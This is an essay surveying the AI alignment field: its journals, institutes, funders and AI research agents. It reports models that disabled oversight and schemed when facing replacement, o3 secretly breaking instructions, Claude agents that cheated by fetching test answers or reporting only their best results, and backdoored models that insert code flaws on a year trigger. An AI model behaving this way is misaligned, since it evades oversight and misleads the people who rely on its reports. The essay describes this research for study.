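Some readers who commented on Transformer's article thought it was a few years out of date. One wrote that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference and that the UK AI Security Institute had made a big effort to involve traditional academics, including through a £15 million grant programme. Another said that training programmes no longer recruit mainly from the communities where concern about AI risk began. These are impressions, and publishing at a general conference does not guarantee a reviewer from the right specialty, as the interpretability dispute showed. Still, the older suspicion has weakened. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety had become a very popular subject among computer science students.

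In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI held an alignment workshop in Seoul for nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. Its report, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes a shared concern that the field's measurements are not yet reliable enough. The workshop is a modest sign of contact between these groups, but the Harvard experiment suggests that a single event produces few new partnerships.

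The Alignment Journal is a more deliberate attempt to bring in outsiders. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* in October that the journal was open for submissions. Its first priority is theoretical work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference. The journal pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of their assessment with each paper. The founders suggested one scheme in which a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered after two weeks, would earn $1,200.

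The founders chose a journal over a conference partly to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Without them, a specialist journal could give the same small community a more official place to approve its own work. The journal's senior editors include university researchers in computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. Researchers may also avoid the journal to protect their careers, as many did with the journal *Complexity*. In its first announcement, the team admitted that the project could fail and that a badly run journal might waste researchers' time.

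Soon after the launch, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review. Together they needed nine reviewers and had three.

Even a successful journal would leave a larger gap in how the field checks its results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes a pilot study that looked for signs of good scientific practice in alignment papers and found that none had independent verification. The pilot covered only alignment, so it does not show whether the rest of AI research does better. More peer review would not necessarily lead to more independent verification, because reviewers usually read a paper without repeating its experiments.

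## What alignment's independent institutes have produced

Several of alignment's independent institutes are now old enough to be judged by whether outsiders use their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Timaeus have focused on theory, while METR and Apollo Research mostly test AI models.

### MIRI and the off switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded MIRI in 2000, when hardly any academics worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of MIRI's best-known ideas is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. In a 2015 paper, three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute showed why this is hard to achieve. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses its off switch. It then has a reason to disable the switch. If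 being switched off is worth more than 10 points, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If both outcomes are worth 10, it will not resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. None of the solutions in the paper met all of the paper's requirements for corrigibility.

Corrigibility has spread further than most ideas in alignment. Anthropic's written principles for Claude discuss how corrigible the model should be, and a fund for corrigibility research opened in 2026. More than 100 people applied to the fund's first round, and eight of them received $132,000 in total, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors. The fund is a weaker sign of outside interest than Anthropic's use of the term, because its manager, Max Harms, has worked at MIRI.

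Another influential idea is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training because it expects this to help it pursue different goals later. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described it in 2019, and Hubinger did part of the work at MIRI. He later joined Anthropic and led a 2024 experiment on a related danger. His team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

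Outsiders have made less use of MIRI's mathematics. The institute's most admired result, logical induction (2016), assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It treats each probability as a price in a betting market and adjusts the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The method is far too slow for practical problems and has had no visible effect on how companies train their models.

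MIRI has lasted for 26 years but has mostly given up the research it was known for. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research secret by default, in case publishing it helped people build dangerous AI. Two years later it said that this research had largely failed. Outsiders could learn little from the failure because they had not seen the work. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its specialists in agent foundations left that year.

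### ARC's problem and METR's measurements

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. That December, ARC published a problem it called "eliciting latent knowledge". In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. People watching the screen see nothing wrong, but the AI may have registered the theft.

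ARC asked how to train an AI to report what it knows. Rewarding it for correct answers to questions people can check is not enough, because an AI that reports the truth and one that reports what a human observer would believe give the same answers to all those questions. Their answers differ only where people are mistaken, and in those cases nobody can tell which answer to reward.

ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes, but nobody solved the problem. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried a related approach, searching language models for an internal pattern that behaved like a belief, in that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite added up to one. A team that included Google DeepMind researchers later showed that this search could find patterns unrelated to truth. ARC had therefore stated a problem clearly enough for outsiders to attempt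 a solution and for other outsiders to find its flaw.

ARC itself moved on to the more mathematical question of how to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure instead of by running it many times. This would help with rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. In a February 2026 copy of ARC's homepage kept by Longterm Wiki, a staff member describes progress in 2025 as the fastest since at least 2022. This is an insider's view, and companies cannot yet use the work to check a leading model.

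METR began as ARC's evaluation team under Beth Barnes and became independent in 2023. It produced the famous story about GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, but its later work is much more careful. Its best-known method, published in 2025, measures the length of tasks an AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds at each. For example, a model might complete 90 per cent of tasks that take people five minutes, 50 per cent that take an hour and 10 per cent that take 12 hours. METR would give it a "time horizon" of one hour, the length at which it succeeds half the time. In its first study using this method, METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

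Forecasters outside METR rely on this measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its original model of AI progress on METR's results, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR also helped develop the idea that a company should decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published their own versions.

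METR has changed its methods as models have improved. Early on, it tested whether an AI could copy itself to other computers and obtain money. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a broader programme that combines work on such abilities with studies of how far AI can automate AI research. METR also stopped developing its own evaluation software and adopted software made by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Shared software makes it easier for groups to repeat each other's tests, much as shared viruses helped the phage group.

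### Apollo's tests for scheming

Marius Hobbhahn and others founded Apollo Research in London in 2023. In 2024 it tested six models in invented situations where scheming would help them reach a goal they had been given. In some, a model discovered that its developers planned to replace it. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by trying to disable the system that monitored them. Summerfield and colleagues criticised studies of this kind for revealing little about what models do without being instructed to pursue a goal.

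Apollo's 2025 study with OpenAI made a clearer comparison, testing the model o3 before and after OpenAI trained it to recall and reason about rules against secretly breaking instructions. Across 26 tests, the rate at which o3 secretly broke instructions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested. When the researchers changed how often it recognised this, its behaviour changed too, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

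AI companies have asked Apollo to test several models before release. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic trained the model further before release and published Apollo's advice, so the public could see how an outside group had influenced the decision. But Anthropic still chose who tested the model and what to publish.

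Apollo also started with an interpretability team, which included co-founder Lee Sharkey. It had stopped this work by 2025, and several of the team moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. They continued their research there, as PARC's engineers did at their new employers.

### Timaeus and the shape of learning

Timaeus, founded in 2023, applies singular learning theory to neural networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models in which many different settings give the same result. Its main quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how freely a model's internal settings, or weights, can vary without reducing its accuracy. Near a good solution, the volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

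For example, if a model has two weights, a and b, and its error is a² + b², the settings with an error below ε form a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the error is just a², b makes no difference, and those settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 makes the circle 100 times smaller but the strip only 10 times smaller.

The theory predicts that learning from n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of

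nL + λ log n,

where L is the average error per example. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, while a more complicated one has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. The simple one wins until n reaches about 43,000, and then the complicated one takes over. This suggests that a network may learn in stages. Timaeus and its collaborators found such stages in a small language model, which learned common pairs of words first, then longer phrases, and later the "induction heads" that continue a repeated pattern.

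Watanabe's formula strictly applies only to an idealised kind of learning that differs from how companies train their models. Many of the published studies that use the learning coefficient come from Timaeus's collaborators, several of them at the University of Melbourne, where Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, used to teach. So far, the evidence of outside use is much weaker for this method than for METR's time horizon.

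### Why tests spread faster than theories

Companies could use METR's and Apollo's work without accepting the institutes' views about AI. A company that doubts its models will ever scheme may still want to know how they behave in Apollo's tests. To use ARC's or Timaeus's theories, its engineers would have to learn unfamiliar mathematics and then wait for a method that works on a large model. Similarly, other disciplines borrowed the Santa Fe Institute's methods much more readily than its general theory.

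However, usefulness to companies is an imperfect measure of an institute's work. Companies may prefer tests that are easy to pass or that reassure customers. Others might also have done METR's and Apollo's work without them, since UK AISI and the companies themselves test models too. MIRI and ARC posed questions that nobody else was asking at the time. Their influence on what others study is harder to measure but may be at least as important.

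### Resolution's larger bet on theory

In 2026 researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded Resolution, a non-profit, to do theoretical work on a much larger scale. They first called it Sequent but renamed it within two weeks because a new software company had the same name (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had held the same post at UK AISI and had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind. Murfet, another founder, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus.

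Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. A few research directors, all reporting to Irving, will choose their own topics and hire their own teams. The founders hope this structure will keep the focus and independence of small groups while letting them share engineers, security and computing. They also want people from different specialties to talk often. They argue that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, there will be few chances to build on one another's results.

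In debate, a method Irving helped to invent, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Theorists may be able to prove that honesty is the best strategy in this game, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy. Specialists in debate therefore need help from people who study how neural networks learn, such as those at Timaeus.

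The founders stayed outside AI companies for two main reasons. If they find that alignment is harder than companies assume, they want to be free to say so loudly ("We might need to yell"). They also think company researchers have converged on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety each year, roughly estimates that more than 500 people work on the standard approach of adjusting models' outputs through further training. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Reed, 2026) that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work. Even Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed an organisation with the independence to raise the alarm in *Import AI 461*.

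### An unusually frank announcement

Resolution's founders admit that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build leading models, and the records of MIRI, ARC and Timaeus support this claim. The founders blame the small size of these organisations, which cannot afford enough engineers or computing. They may be right, but the theories could also be wrong, or correct but decades away from practical use. A larger organisation would solve only the lack of resources. The founders hope to prove guarantees under simpler assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not expect to prove that neural networks are safe.

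The founders also concede that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting them from other groups. For now, Resolution does not plan to hire or develop people who still need substantial mentoring. They recognise that healthy sciences bring together researchers of different generations, and have asked for ideas on how to create posts for younger researchers elsewhere.

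This is a loss to the field. Timaeus had described its main work as research and research training, and several of its leaders now belong to an organisation that leaves training to others. If 30 of Resolution's researchers would otherwise each have mentored one newcomer every two years, the field would lose 15 trainees a year. One founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, does take MATS fellows, but MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes projects in recruitment, incentives and research operations rather than alignment theory.

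Resolution has raised money very quickly. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant, more than its original target. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Part of the guaranteed sum is for grants to other groups. Resolution has begun hiring, with pay well above what non-profits and universities usually offer. It is too young to judge by its research, and the size of the grant shows only that one donor had confidence in its founders.

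### One foundation behind much of the field

That donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It was also the Future of Humanity Institute's largest funder, and at first it will be Resolution's only funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

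Manifund's list of funders roughly shows who else pays for AI safety. Many of its figures are guesses, it defines the field more broadly than Coefficient Giving does, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
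| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from about 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. But the money is less varied than the number of funders suggests. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortune through Facebook, provide most of Coefficient Giving's funds. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and contributes to Lightcone Commons. The OpenAI Foundation would be the second-largest donor, but by November it had not published a list of the AI safety grants it had been finalising in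 June.

A large donor can make grants quickly. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Capecchi might have welcomed such a funder in 1980. But a mistake by those two people can matter a great deal to an institute with no other funder to turn to.

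Funding Anthropalypse's *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that the field would be safer with several large donors. Jack Lewars, who wrote the essay, recalls strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He runs an advisory service for rich donors and acknowledges that he therefore has an interest in the outcome. He takes seriously the objection that more donors would worsen the unilateralist's curse, since a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer.

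Suppose each donor has a 5 per cent chance of backing a particular harmful project and a 70 per cent chance of rejecting a strange but valuable one. With five donors who judge independently, the chance that at least one backs the harmful project rises to 23 per cent, and the chance that all five reject the valuable one falls to 17 per cent. Both changes will be smaller if the donors hire the same kind of people and share opinions with each other.

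New money may come mainly from AI companies' shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares as planned. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much investors think those companies are worth. An institute that persuaded a government to delay new models could reduce its own donors' wealth.

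Some organisations have tried to limit such conflicts. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters still include Coefficient Giving and a fund backed by an industry body.

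### Britain's Alignment Project

Governments could provide steadier support, and Britain has made the most relevant attempt. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, which gives researchers up to £1 million each, along with computing and advice. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and chose 60. The £27 million available comes to about £450,000 per project.

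Like Warren Weaver, the project's staff looked for people who already had posts in established sciences. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. The project does not ask these researchers to leave their disciplines.

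UK AISI's Alignment Project is only a partial alternative to private money. Its supporters include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the British government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The programme has also been unsteady. UK AISI promised a second round for summer 2026, but its web page *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

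Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the project have left for Resolution. UK AISI has not linked their departure to the missing round. But losing the people who understand a programme can damage it even when its funding continues, as the Hartford Foundation found when deans left the medical schools it supported.

### Less time than earlier fields had

Most of the fields that offer lessons for alignment had decades to grow. Quantum computing grew slowly for more than 20 years, and the molecular biologists the Rockefeller Foundation supported won their Nobel Prizes an average of about 19 years after receiving its support. Some forecasters think alignment has far less time.

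The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly more, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Forecasts that can move by more than a year in three months are a poor basis for precise plans. They are still a good reason to compare investments by how soon they produce results, because a doctoral student who starts in 2026 will not finish until about 2030.

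Suppose a donor can pay either to train a doctoral student, who will later do 20 years of alignment research, or to help an experienced scientist switch fields now. The scientist will do one year's work before 2028 and five more afterwards. If there is an even chance that AI takes over the research in 2028, the student would do an average of 10 years' work and the scientist 3.5, but only the scientist would do any before 2028. The scientist is the better investment if that early year is worth more than 7.5 years of later work. The choice therefore depends largely on how useful people will be once AI does a large share of the research.

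### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI can already do a great deal of alignment research when people define the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. A method scored 1 if the stronger model did as well as it would have with correct training labels, and 0 if the weak supervision brought no gain. The agents did far better than a method tuned by people. When Anthropic applied the agents' best method to new kinds of task, it scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding.

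Deciding which experiment to run next is a harder skill. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, so good programming could not make up for poor judgement. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two per problem, and only the best human attempt at each was used for comparison.

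The study measured skill by how much computing a researcher needed. A model that reached the best expert's score with half the computing would rate 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated 2.3, so it needed about 43 per cent as much computing as the expert, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. The estimate is uncertain because the study used only eight problems, and the true rating could plausibly lie between 1.15 and 4.37.

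By this measure, the leading models' skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Yet Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores, which continued to double about every 14.6 months. Over a year, the first trend would mean a 16-fold improvement and the second less than a twofold one. Both can be true if scores rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, because a slightly better final score can then correspond to a large reduction in computing.

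TasteVal gives every researcher a fixed problem. Choosing a problem worth solving is a different skill, and the one a field without a paradigm most needs. Models seem weaker at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

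The human judgements used as the standard were also unreliable. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgements, and that before doing so they agreed with one another hardly more often than chance. The reply accepted both points. If experienced alignment researchers cannot agree on which proposal is better until they have discussed it, the test partly measures how unsettled their field is.

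*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose similar broad directions but fell well behind in their specific ideas. This test avoids relying on a small panel but has a different flaw, since a model would score worse for having a better idea than anyone published that year.

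### Fewer trainees or better judges

This evidence could mean that training people matters less than it did. Many fellowship projects consist of experiments that AI agents can already run, and a beginner who needs years to become independent may be ready too late to help. On this view, a donor should spend more on computing and on a few experienced people who can direct many agents, as Resolution plans to do.

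The other reading is that people who can judge AI-made research matter more, because there will be much more of it. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of experiments and two weeks of deciding what to do and whether to believe the results. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks instead of ten. Judgement then takes up 71 per cent of the time, up from 20, and speeding up the experiments further can save at most another 0.8 weeks.

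Agents also need careful supervision. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude sometimes cheated by obtaining the test answers from a remote computer or by reporting only its best results. Anthropic used another Claude model to check about 1,600 records of the agents' work for cheating. The agents mostly refined already published methods. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same published technique. Researchers who relied on such agents could improve their existing methods very quickly without noticing that they needed different ones.

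The second reading is more convincing for now, especially for theoretical work, where an agent has no score to measure whether it has asked the right question. That could change quickly if models learn to choose problems as fast as they have learned to choose experiments. But the second reading doesn't imply that the field needs more beginners. Resolution's founders think research judgement comes from long experience and close mentoring, and a 12-week fellowship offers little of either.

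Experienced people from other disciplines could help sooner. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These mathematicians already know how to find the error in a plausible proof, but they would have to learn from alignment researchers which theorems would make an AI system safer. Alignment researchers do not yet agree on which theorems those are.
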